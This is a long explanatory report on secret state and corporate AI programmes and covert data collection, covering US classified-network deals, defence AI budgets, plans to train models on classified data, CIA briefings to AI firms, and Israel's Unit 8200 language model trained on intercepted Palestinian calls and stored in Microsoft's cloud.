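# Secret AI programmes and covert data collection: what is known and who can hold them to account

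## What is a secret AI programme, and what does it need?

A secret AI programme is an AI project whose existence, purpose, data or capabilities its owner withholds from the public. A government may classify these details, or a company may treat them as confidential. Armies, intelligence agencies and the companies that build the largest models all run such programmes. Some of the systems learn from the private messages, phone calls and personal records of people who often never agreed to this and never hear of it. Covert collection means obtaining personal or confidential data without the knowledge or meaningful consent of the people it concerns. A programme can be secret without covert collection, as when a company doesn't disclose a model trained on licensed books. Covertly collected data can also end up in a publicly known product.

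The secrecy is rarely total. Spy chiefs like to mention that their agencies use AI, but they give few details. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, researchers at the campaign group Privacy International had to piece together how British agencies use AI from leaked documents, vague procurement notices and public statements.

### Who runs the programme, and what keeps it secret

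In a state programme, government staff build or operate the model themselves, as the Israeli army reportedly did with a language model trained on intercepted calls. In a company programme, a developer trains a model and decides alone what to disclose about it. The developer may use the model within its own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. This is known as internal deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, identifies these internally used systems as a particular gap in outsiders' knowledge.

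A company can also run a programme for a state or together with one. Until a dispute in early 2026, Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, was one of the very few language models approved for the US Defense Department's classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that, under a 2024 deal, the software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division ran the secure platforms that hosted it. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements, and *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported that they covered companies including Nvidia, Google and SpaceX.

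Who runs a programme affects which legal powers apply to it. The American Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not private companies. A consumer-protection regulator can pursue a company but has little power over a spy agency. If an agency and a company run a programme together, a question about it can easily be outside the scope of both the Act and the regulator.

Secrecy takes three forms. Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosure would harm national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the material, and in the United States a person who leaks it can go to prison. Trade secrecy protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The owner can sue someone who takes the information, but can also publish it at any time, and a court can order its disclosure under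 seal. The third form is non-disclosure, where the holder does not release the information. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the National Security Agency, the American agency for electronic spying, was taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, and an outsider cannot tell whether any rule prevented disclosure.

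These forms of secrecy need different remedies. A legislature can end plain non-disclosure by requiring publication. A regulator with powers of inspection can examine trade secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies sometimes need trade secrets, but notes that they make independent study harder. Classified material requires either declassification or an overseer with clearance. A single contract may contain all three kinds of material.

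### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with the function 2x + 5, which has two such numbers, 2 and 5. Changing them to 4 and 7 changes the output for x = 3 from 11 to 19.

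A new model's weights are random, so its output is gibberish. Training software gives it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, measures the error in the model's prediction, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first and most expensive round of training is called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

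Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. It also changes the weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can do it. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, the search company Perplexity and the chip maker Nvidia fine-tuned them into models of their own. For this reason, the U.S. Copyright Office warns that referring loosely to a model's "training" can obscure which data was used, for what purpose and by whom. A developer might truthfully deny using intercepted calls while an agency fine-tunes a copy of the same model on them.

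Retrieval does not change a model's weights. Given a question, the model writes a search query. The surrounding software runs the query against an outside database and adds the documents it finds to the model's prompt, and the model uses that text to answer. In the Copyright Office's example, Claude uses a web search engine to answer a question about a television award. The mechanism would be the same if the search engine were replaced with an agency's archive of intelligence reports. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software, in tightly controlled parts of a classified environment. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, models in such settings could until then only read classified material. The Pentagon was discussing letting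 companies also train military versions of their models on it.

With retrieval, an operator can delete a file from the database to put it out of the model's reach, or make it available to some users and not others. The operator loses both controls once a model is trained on the file, because the file's influence is spread across the model's weights and remains after the file is deleted. Sometimes a model can also reproduce passages of its training data, which is called memorisation. The Copyright Office cites research in which one model, GPT-J 6B, had memorised at least one per cent of a training set of more than 200 million documents. AI companies told the Office that memorisation was rare and unintended. The Office replied, fairly, that even one per cent may not be trivial at this scale.

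American officials have worked through these steps most explicitly in copyright law. The US Copyright Office treats copying works into a dataset as one act that may infringe, and further copying during training as another. Deleting the dataset afterwards does not cure the first. The Office also thinks that weights can themselves be infringing copies if they have memorised enough protected expression, according to a commentary on Mondaq, and that retrieval is a possible infringement too, according to a second commentary there. This is an agency's advice in a pre-publication version, and courts may decide otherwise. Privacy and surveillance law divide the process at other points, such as capture, search, storage and sharing, but the same difficulty arises because permission to record a call for one purpose may not settle whether anyone can train a model on it.

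### What a powerful model needs, and what leaves a trace

Building a leading model from scratch takes compute (the chips, power and data centres that train and run it), a lot of data, skilled staff and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The largest training runs probably used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to a summary of that report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

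Compute is the hardest of these to hide. A few manufacturers make nearly all the suitable chips, and the chips need a building, a grid connection and cooling, which suppliers, utilities and people studying satellite images can notice. It is harder to detect what the chips are running. Spending appears in budgets and tenders, but the descriptions are often vague. For example, Privacy International points to an extra £330 million over four years for a British national security investment fund, announced in July 2025 for technologies with both civilian and military uses, "which may include AI". Recruitment leaves traces in job advertisements and career histories, and employees sometimes talk.

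Data leaves the faintest trace. A copied file is still where it was, so its owner has nothing to miss.

All this helps an outsider spot an attempt to train a leading model from scratch, but it helps much less with cheaper methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The report also gives a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. Freely downloadable weights make secret development easier still. The Copyright Office cites figures from the model-sharing site Hugging Face showing that users downloaded one version of Llama 3 more than six million times in a single month. An agency that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own intercepts, or connects it to its own files, needs no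 new power station and quite possibly no new budget line. The programmes that raise the most serious questions about private data may therefore be among the hardest to detect.

### How covert collection happens

Data can reach a programme by at least seven routes.

- Interception captures calls, messages or internet traffic in transit, including those of people who merely communicated with a target, which intelligence lawyers call incidental collection.
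- By purchase, an agency or company acquires location histories, browsing records and the like from data brokers, firms that trade in personal data; American officials speak of commercially available information.
- A body may reuse records it already holds, such as tax files, patient notes or old customer emails, for a purpose nobody mentioned when it gathered them.
- A company may change its terms of service so that anyone who goes on using the product counts as having agreed to training.
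- Scraping software copies web pages, posts and pictures in bulk, and a developer can also simply copy an archive that somebody else has assembled.
- A deceptive app offers one thing, a game perhaps, and quietly sends contacts, locations or recordings somewhere else.
- Theft covers the hacker who breaks into a system and the insider who carries data out of it.

Covert collection can be lawful, for example when a judge has approved an interception or a user has clicked "accept". Publicly available material may still not be free to take, and the Copyright Office distinguishes it from works whose owners have authorised the copying. Stolen data can pass to a broker and then to a buyer who does not ask where it came from, under a contract that looks like an ordinary purchase. The Office also notes, from public reporting, that major developers often keep their datasets after training for future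 projects.

### Accountability as four questions

People use the word accountability for almost anything good in government. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor, such as a minister or an agency, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

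The account has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the forum questions the actor, and the forum passes judgement. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if the forum never imposes any, because it distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He counts fines, criminal penalties, forced resignation, bad publicity and a veto by the forum as consequences. An ombudsman with no power to punish can still secure redress. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because publishing a document does not oblige anyone to examine it or the publisher to answer for it.

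Bovens was writing about public authority in the European Union, but his definition is now used elsewhere. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications of language models, builds on it and makes explicit the standards against which the forum judges. The objection most relevant to secret programmes comes from *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), which argues that a two-sided relation between regulator and developer leaves out the people whom the system affects, and that the regulator over time comes to see things more as the developer does. It proposes making the public a third party that can hold the forum itself to account, including by going to court. The objection is sound but hard to meet when the forum works in private and the people affected do not know that they are.

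For secret AI the definition comes down to four questions.

No forum can examine a programme it has never heard of, so it matters who knows about it. Those who know may be two ministers and a committee with clearance; they need not include the public.

Knowing about a secret AI programme is different from having the power to summon witnesses and see documents. An engineer on the project knows a great deal about it but cannot demand an explanation from anyone.

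A veto over a secret AI programme matters most before training begins. Suppliers have some leverage, but it is limited because the customer can switch to another company. Anthropic insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, wanting the software for "all lawful purposes", and designated the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic has contested in court. An official told reporters that by September 2026 about 90 per cent of the transition from Anthropic to other companies' models on classified systems was complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

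Bovens describes accountability as retrospective by nature, although he allows that the prospect of it can also prevent misconduct. The delay is a problem with AI because an inquiry that reports two years late can order an agency to delete the intercepted calls, but the model trained on them will still exist.

### Three grades of evidence

Much of what people say about secret programmes is impossible to check, so the source of each claim matters. A claim counts as established when documents or court findings support it. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the news site The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The pages establish that in July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the American armed forces. Officials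 had blacked out large parts, and The Intercept had received only one of the later agreements for classified networks, OpenAI's. The documents therefore establish part of what the companies promised, but not what the systems went on to do.

A reported claim rests on journalists' unnamed sources. One example is the plan to train models on classified data, which The Decoder took from MIT Technology Review, which in turn cited an unidentified US defence official. The account is detailed, describing accredited data centres and an initial trial with unclassified satellite images, but its only source is that official, whose word reaches the reader through two publications.

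The 90 per cent figure for the move away from Anthropic comes from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He gave it on the record, so it is certain that he said it. The figure itself is less certain, because he had a dispute to win and nobody without a security clearance can check it.

Conjecture covers what is feared, inferred or possible. Privacy International concludes that the British agencies use AI with few guardrails or consequences, and says "we suspect" the same of most other agencies around the world. The suspicion is reasonable because such agencies have many legal exemptions, but the group's research focused on the United Kingdom.

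## How do governments build and run AI in secret?

American defence and intelligence agencies get most of their language models from companies that also sell chatbots to the public. The secrecy comes mainly from where a copy of the model runs and who can access it. Outsiders know far more about the United States than about other countries, because it publishes much of its defence budget and its officials and contractors talk about their work.

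### Sealed buildings and separate networks

Classified networks never connect to the public internet, so an analyst can't log in to a commercial chatbot from one. The supplier has to install a copy of its model on machines inside the network. For the most sensitive intelligence, those machines sit in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, a sealed room or building accredited by the government. According to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), cleared staff must run the hardware, and auditing and controls on the model are built in. An agency can't simply rent part of a commercial cloud, because customers there share data centres, add capacity when they like and connect over the open internet.

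US spy agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, which first appeared in The New York Times in May 2026. The data centres for this work are physically separate from ordinary ones. Amazon announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud in 2025.

This separation has contributed to a shortage. The newest models need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which requires a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. The agencies hadn't budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could supply both, and a company can't quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use. As a result, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic's Mythos model runs better on the new chips but also works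 on the previous generation. To get round the shortage, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, authorised the NSA to keep using Anthropic's technology, although the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The Next Web identifies accreditation, not chips, as the bottleneck, and the two accounts are compatible. CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI developers, had more than a gigawatt of power in use in early 2026, but an agency can't run classified work on CoreWeave's hardware until it is in an accredited room. In July CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced a plan to provide such rooms. CoreWeave would provide its platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, secure design and cyber operations. They intend to offer a classified cloud for training and running models, with links to military units that have no permanent connection. According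 to CoreWeave's filing, the companies had not yet signed definitive agreements.

Inside the network, further software connects the analyst to the model. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The software searches a library of classified reports that she has clearance to read and passes the relevant details to the model, which writes the answer. Many such systems then erase the exchange. If she asks about agents in China, the software finds nothing, because her library holds no reports on them and the model was never trained on any. Intelligence agencies call this compartmentalisation, which means that staff see only the secrets their task requires.

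GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-publicised chatbot platform, had attracted more than a million users by April 2026, but it handled only unclassified work. A Pentagon official told Fortune that the department wanted AI tools at every level of classification, but declined to discuss the timetable or technical design.

### Contracts agency by agency

Setty reported agreements of 1 May 2026 that let more companies put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. These companies accepted "any lawful use" of their products, wording that Anthropic had resisted. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not cover the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so OpenAI and the NSA needed a separate deal. The NSA's contract with Anthropic, which was nearly complete in May, is classified.

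A press release about one of these deals therefore shows which companies may enter a network, but not which agencies use which models, or for what. Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all declined to comment to the Times because the work is classified. Some of their employees hold clearances and know much more, but the law requires them to keep it secret.

### Money requested and money voted

Current and former officials, whom the Times didn't name, said the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, with part of the sum going to infrastructure to power and cool them. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, criticised the reporting as "selectively sourced" but declined to discuss the shortfall. Congress still had to approve the money before it could be released. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million within existing budgets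 to get computing capacity sooner.

The Pentagon has made a much larger request publicly, asking for $29.5 billion for what it calls the AI Arsenal in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* quotes budget documents in which officials describe plans to build SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites while buying the first supercomputers to fill them. The government would own the infrastructure, which would be a considerable change from running models in Amazon's cloud and might mean that fewer company employees know what runs there.

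Other published figures seem to overlap with this one. Mondaq's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* lists $46 billion over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal". Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a $4.2 billion procurement line that had no money in the previous two years and doesn't identify the agency that will run the programme. The smaller sums may be parts of the larger ones, so adding them could count the same computers twice.

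Whether the Pentagon gets any of this money depends on an unusual procedure. Congress normally funds the armed forces through yearly appropriations, which in practice need 60 votes in the Senate. The Pentagon instead made $350 billion of its request one-time "mandatory" money, which Congress can approve with a simple Senate majority through a procedure called reconciliation. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists AI among the priorities for which the Pentagon sought money this way. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department, assigns $102.5 billion of the total to next-generation technology and autonomy, the heading that includes AI.

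Congress has shown little enthusiasm for the $350 billion request. The House defence policy bill published in May left it out, as MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* noted. In July the House passed a budget plan that allowed $60 billion for defence through reconciliation, about a sixth of the request and less than the Pentagon wanted for the technology heading alone. The Senate put off voting on its own plan, which had the same figure, until after the August recess. In late August, *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Congress had enacted none of the 2027 defence budget. The House plan also contained $13 billion for intelligence. Some of that might be meant for the secret chip request, but this is a guess, and CSIS doesn't connect the two.

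In November the Senate Appropriations Committee took a different approach, with a bill that would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory requests into ordinary yearly funding. The bill is not yet law. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that the Pentagon had moved core needs into one-time money, and pointed out that the department had committed only half of the previous such package almost a year after Congress passed it. According to *Defense, 2027*, the committee's bill summary, $40.6 billion would go to new missile contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else the committee moved. Even if the AI Arsenal received all of that, it would get less than half of the $29.5 billion.

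The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, incorporates the yearly intelligence act, but an authorisation act sets policy and doesn't supply money. Stopgap bills, which extend the previous year's budget when Congress misses its deadline, do supply money. However, the Pentagon can't use them to start new programmes without a special exception, and they don't extend funds from reconciliation. So of the sums described here, only the $800 million had a source that didn't depend on Congress passing a new law.

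Even if Congress approved everything requested, the public budget would show only part of the military's AI spending. About 70 per cent of the reconciliation request would go to accounts managed by the Secretary of Defense's office, with few public details of the activities, and CSIS warns that this limits congressional oversight. In June the White House sent Congress an emergency request, mainly for the Iran war, that included $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" without specifying the capabilities. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, adds that commands buy most of their software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for training and repairs. His employer sells AI planning software to the military and would benefit from the dedicated budget line he wants, but he is probably right about the accounts. If so, a command can use an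 AI system every day without a budget line that mentions it.

Buildings are harder to hide than software. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported in June that the House Appropriations Committee had added a requirement to scrutinise proposed data centres on military bases.

### Training on secrets

Under the arrangements described so far, a model processes classified reports but isn't trained on them. The plan reported in March 2026 would change that. A company such as OpenAI or xAI would supply a copy of its model, and the Pentagon would place it in an accredited data centre, where training on classified data would produce a separate military version. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance, according to The Decoder. Earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition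 models and commercially available data.

Training a model on classified records is attractive because it could improve the model's answers. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that the model could respond in more detail to a situation that resembles a past one the public never heard about. With retrieval, a model can use only the few documents that a search finds, and the search can miss things. Training could make the model more broadly familiar with the whole archive.

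Training a model on classified material means losing compartmentalisation. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, doesn't expect the secrets to reach the public, since the trained copy would stay in military hands. He worries about leaks inside the department, where one model might serve people with different clearances. While the model only reads documents, the access of the analyst who works on Iraq depends on which library the software opens for her. Once someone has trained the model on the Chinese reports too, that control is gone, because every user gets answers from the same weights. The former CIA analyst Brian Raymond told German that if every assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". Raymond's company sells software for the retrieval approach, so he has an interest in the comparison, but Mehta, who doesn't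 sell it, makes much the same point.

An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, or restrict a model to people cleared for all of its training data. Training separate models would be expensive, and either option would lose much of the benefit of learning from the whole archive.

The Pentagon would own the data, but the accounts of the plan in The Decoder and Engadget don't cover who would own the trained copy of the model or who could order its deletion. The weights would start as the company's property, but training would shape them with government secrets. The company couldn't take that copy back, and the Pentagon might want to keep using it after the contract ended. This also matters to people outside the government, because the material under discussion includes surveillance reports. If a report describes a private conversation, the weights could retain a trace of it.

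Later developments would make the plan easier to carry out. The May agreements brought more companies' models onto classified networks, CoreWeave and Leidos included training in the services they hope to sell, and the AI Arsenal would provide the chips. None of this shows that training on classified data has begun, and the March report relied on one unnamed official.

### Secrets for the AI companies

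Agencies can also share secrets with companies. On 8 December 2026 The Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work with leading American developers. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) reproduces the Post's statement that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving companies foreign trade secrets for competitive gain.

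The account comes from three unnamed officials, one current and two former. According to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026), which summarises the Post's article, one former official said the CIA had created a new internal unit for the work. The current official and a former one said the briefings went to the main developers of language models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The Post couldn't confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment, and the companies either declined or didn't respond. The current official said Congress had been told.

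For decades the CIA avoided stealing foreign firms' secrets to benefit American ones. Presidents and agency heads thought that spies should protect national security, not help individual businesses, and feared that giving stolen secrets to chosen companies would distort the market. In 2014 President Obama put this policy in writing, with an order against collecting intelligence to give American companies an advantage. President Biden repeated it in a 2022 order on electronic surveillance, which bans collecting foreign trade secrets for that purpose. The CIA declined to say how the briefings are consistent with the 2022 order.

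Both presidents restricted the purpose of collection, so the CIA could reply that it spies on Chinese AI to protect national security, and that telling companies about the results is a separate decision. It could add that the 2022 order concerns electronic surveillance, so a report from a human informant might fall outside it. The first argument would weaken if a permanent unit briefed companies and the agency began choosing what to collect based on their questions, because helping them would then be one of the purposes. Nobody outside the government can tell whether that has happened.

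Supporters of sharing argue that the old restraint was one-sided. American officials accuse China of taking American technology on a large scale and passing it to Chinese firms, including F-35 fighter data, microchip designs and genetically modified corn seeds. American agencies already brief companies on cyber threats to their intellectual property. During the Cold War the CIA gave stolen Soviet weapons plans to American defence contractors, who used them to design aircraft and missiles that could beat the Soviet Union's.

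These arguments support some kinds of briefing better than others. Chinese theft is a good reason to warn a company which of its technologies Chinese spies are after, but a weaker reason to tell it where Chinese developers are making progress or are stuck, which could help it choose its own research. The Cold War comparison is imperfect because those contractors were building weapons for the government, while AI developers also sell their models to businesses and the public. The best argument for telling companies about Chinese developers' progress is that a lead in AI is now itself a matter of national security. If so, it is very hard to separate protecting the country from helping particular companies.

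The reports describe briefings, and it is unknown whether any of the material has entered a company's computer systems or influenced a model. *China breaks silence on report of CIA help for US AI firms* (The News International, 2026) says that China voiced concern within a day. That reaction doesn't confirm the reports, since Beijing had the same newspaper article the public had.

### Britain and China

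There is much less evidence on Britain. Privacy International's research gives some idea of how British agencies use AI, but little about the machines they run it on. The closest thing to a budget figure is the investment fund it mentions. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to a small number of government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain. The Times report doesn't identify the British recipients, so it doesn't show whether a British spy agency was among them, let alone whether one ran the model on a classified network.

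Most of the claims about China come from its rivals or from commentators. Defence Blog asserts that the People's Liberation Army uses AI tools to combine intelligence, operate drones and wage electronic warfare, but cites no document or named witness. The claim is plausible but remains conjecture without evidence. Even if true, it would not show that the army secretly trains its own large models. Washington barred exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, so a Chinese programme would have to use other chips or obtain these illegally. The same applies to China's civilian developers, so this indirect clue does not show what the army runs.

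The CIA presumably has better evidence. If the Post's account is right, American AI companies now have some of it, but the public still has to rely on sources like these.

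## What happened when an army trained a language model on intercepted calls?

The Israeli army's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, trained a language model on calls and messages it had intercepted from Palestinians in the occupied territories. The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call revealed the project in March 2025 in a joint investigation, which +972 published as *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. The army had begun this work well over a year before March 2026, when the Pentagon was reportedly still discussing whether to train models on surveillance reports.

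### Ordinary calls as training data

Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, talked about it at a Tel Aviv conference in 2024. He said that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the army set up a team in the hope that AI agents would read all of Israel's intelligence every five minutes and predict who the next terrorist would be. The team made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to give Unit 8200 direct access to its model or to let the unit build it into an internal, offline system. Existing models also handled only standard Arabic, the language of newspapers and official speech. The army needed a model based on the dialects people speak on the phone, which Sayedoff called "the dialects that hate us".

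A model needs many examples of a dialect to learn it, but people rarely write spoken Arabic down. One unnamed source said that transcripts of calls and WhatsApp chats don't exist online in the quantity that training requires. Unit 8200 had plenty of this material because it had been intercepting Palestinians' communications for years. It already used smaller models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew.

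Training a language model on intercepted calls made ordinary conversations valuable. A security source gave the example of someone phoning a friend to say he is waiting outside the school. An analyst would ignore the call, but the source said that for the model "it's gold". An agency training a model therefore has a reason to keep every recording, including those it would have little reason to keep if it were only looking for suspects.

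One source said the training data contained 100 billion words, only part of which came from surveillance of Palestinians. At 150 words a minute, that is about 11 million hours of speech. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the investigation, added that the material included Lebanese dialects and that the unit taught the model the military vocabulary of armed groups.

The unit found the expertise it lacked among reservists called up after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It sought out those who worked on language models at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, co-founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said that it has employees who do reserve duty in various countries and that this work is not connected to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.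 OpenAI's refusal may have slowed the army down, but it didn't stop the project, because the army could still draw on the industry's knowledge through reservists.

### What the army wanted from the model

Sources expected the model to answer questions about particular people. Goshen said of such tools in general that an officer could ask whether two people had ever met, instead of using "primitive search tools" on scattered records. An intelligence source who had followed the army's work on language models described broader uses, including tracking human rights activists and monitoring Palestinian construction in Area C, the part of the West Bank under full Israeli control.

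Language models sometimes make up answers, as Goshen acknowledged. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch feared that the army would use such answers to incriminate people. A wrong answer would be hard to correct in the West Bank, where the army can hold Palestinians in administrative detention for six months, and then extend the detention, without charge or trial and on undisclosed evidence. Several sources said that a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone.

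Israeli intelligence sources were less concerned about accuracy than about the number of arrests. They said the smaller models had already led to significantly more arrests, because commanders who knew no Arabic could read translated intercepts themselves and pick suspects from ever longer lists. One source said that sometimes a commander just "wants 100 arrests per month".

Those accounts describe the smaller models. The large one was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had deployed it. Their investigation contains no evidence that the army finished the model or arrested anyone because of it.

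### Named and unnamed sources

The best evidence that the project existed is Sayedoff's talk, which he gave in public and under his own name the year before the investigation appeared. He said his team had tried to collect "all the data the State of Israel has ever had in Arabic" and had used "psychotic amounts" of intelligence material. He may have exaggerated the scale to impress a conference audience, but Goshen's confirmation makes it very hard to doubt that the army was building such a model, and three unnamed Israeli security sources also confirmed it. The figure of 100 billion words, the use of everyday calls and the state of the training come only from unnamed sources.

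In two replies to the press, the army neither confirmed nor denied that the model exists. It did not answer the reporters' specific questions, citing the sensitivity of the information, but said that professionals lead a rigorous process whenever it uses technological tools, to make the intelligence as accurate as possible. It told The Jerusalem Post that it uses a variety of methods against terrorist activity and could not give details of how it processes information.

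A former Western spy chief, also unnamed, said that Israel's use of Palestinian communications let it apply AI in ways "that would not be acceptable" to other agencies. Reports of the Pentagon's plan have since made that difference look smaller, although American law gives some of the people in the Pentagon's files protections that Palestinians lack.

### The calls in Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 the same three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was keeping a vast archive of Palestinian calls on Microsoft's servers. This time they drew on leaked company documents as well as 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store those of millions of people. In late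 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the company's engineers then worked with the unit on a separate, customised area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. Dozens of army units bought cloud services from Microsoft, so some of this data may have belonged to units other than Unit 8200. JNS's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a later Guardian figure of up to 8,000 terabytes for the intercepted calls. Neither of the +972 articles connects this archive with the language model. The unit may well have trained the model on some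 of the same recordings, but that is conjecture.

Three intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and often as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. An officer who had served there said that when the army had no good reason to arrest someone, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Several sources insisted that it had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Both accounts can be true, because the archive covers almost everyone.

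Microsoft said that it had never been aware of the surveillance of civilians, that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes. One intelligence source found it hard to believe that the company's Israeli managers were unaware, since they had heard that the unit was running out of space for audio files.

### Two inquiries and a partial cut-off

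Microsoft had already investigated itself, and announced in May 2025 that it had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025). It admitted, however, that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second inquiry.

On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting. He mentioned the defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain cloud and AI services for one military unit. Smith's account is hard to reconcile with the army's statement in August that Microsoft was not working with it on "the storage or processing of data".

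Microsoft promises its customers privacy, so the investigators did not open the stored files and relied on the company's own financial statements, emails and internal documents. The promise did not protect the Palestinians whose voices were in the files, because they were not customers. Microsoft confirmed that the ministry used its storage and AI services, but without opening the files it could not confirm that they were intercepted calls. That claim still depends on the journalists' sources. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

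The cut-off may have done the unit very little harm. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that unnamed military officials told Israeli media the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. The officials had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, but The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites Guardian reports that someone appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands after the August article, and that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

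### What followed in 2026

In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, was stepping down. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) credited him with strong growth and said he was moving to a new career in technology and AI. *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, in the Israeli business paper Globes, instead links his departure to an investigation by headquarters into whether the subsidiary was open about how the defence ministry used Microsoft's systems. Several managers in the subsidiary's governance department also left, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the office.

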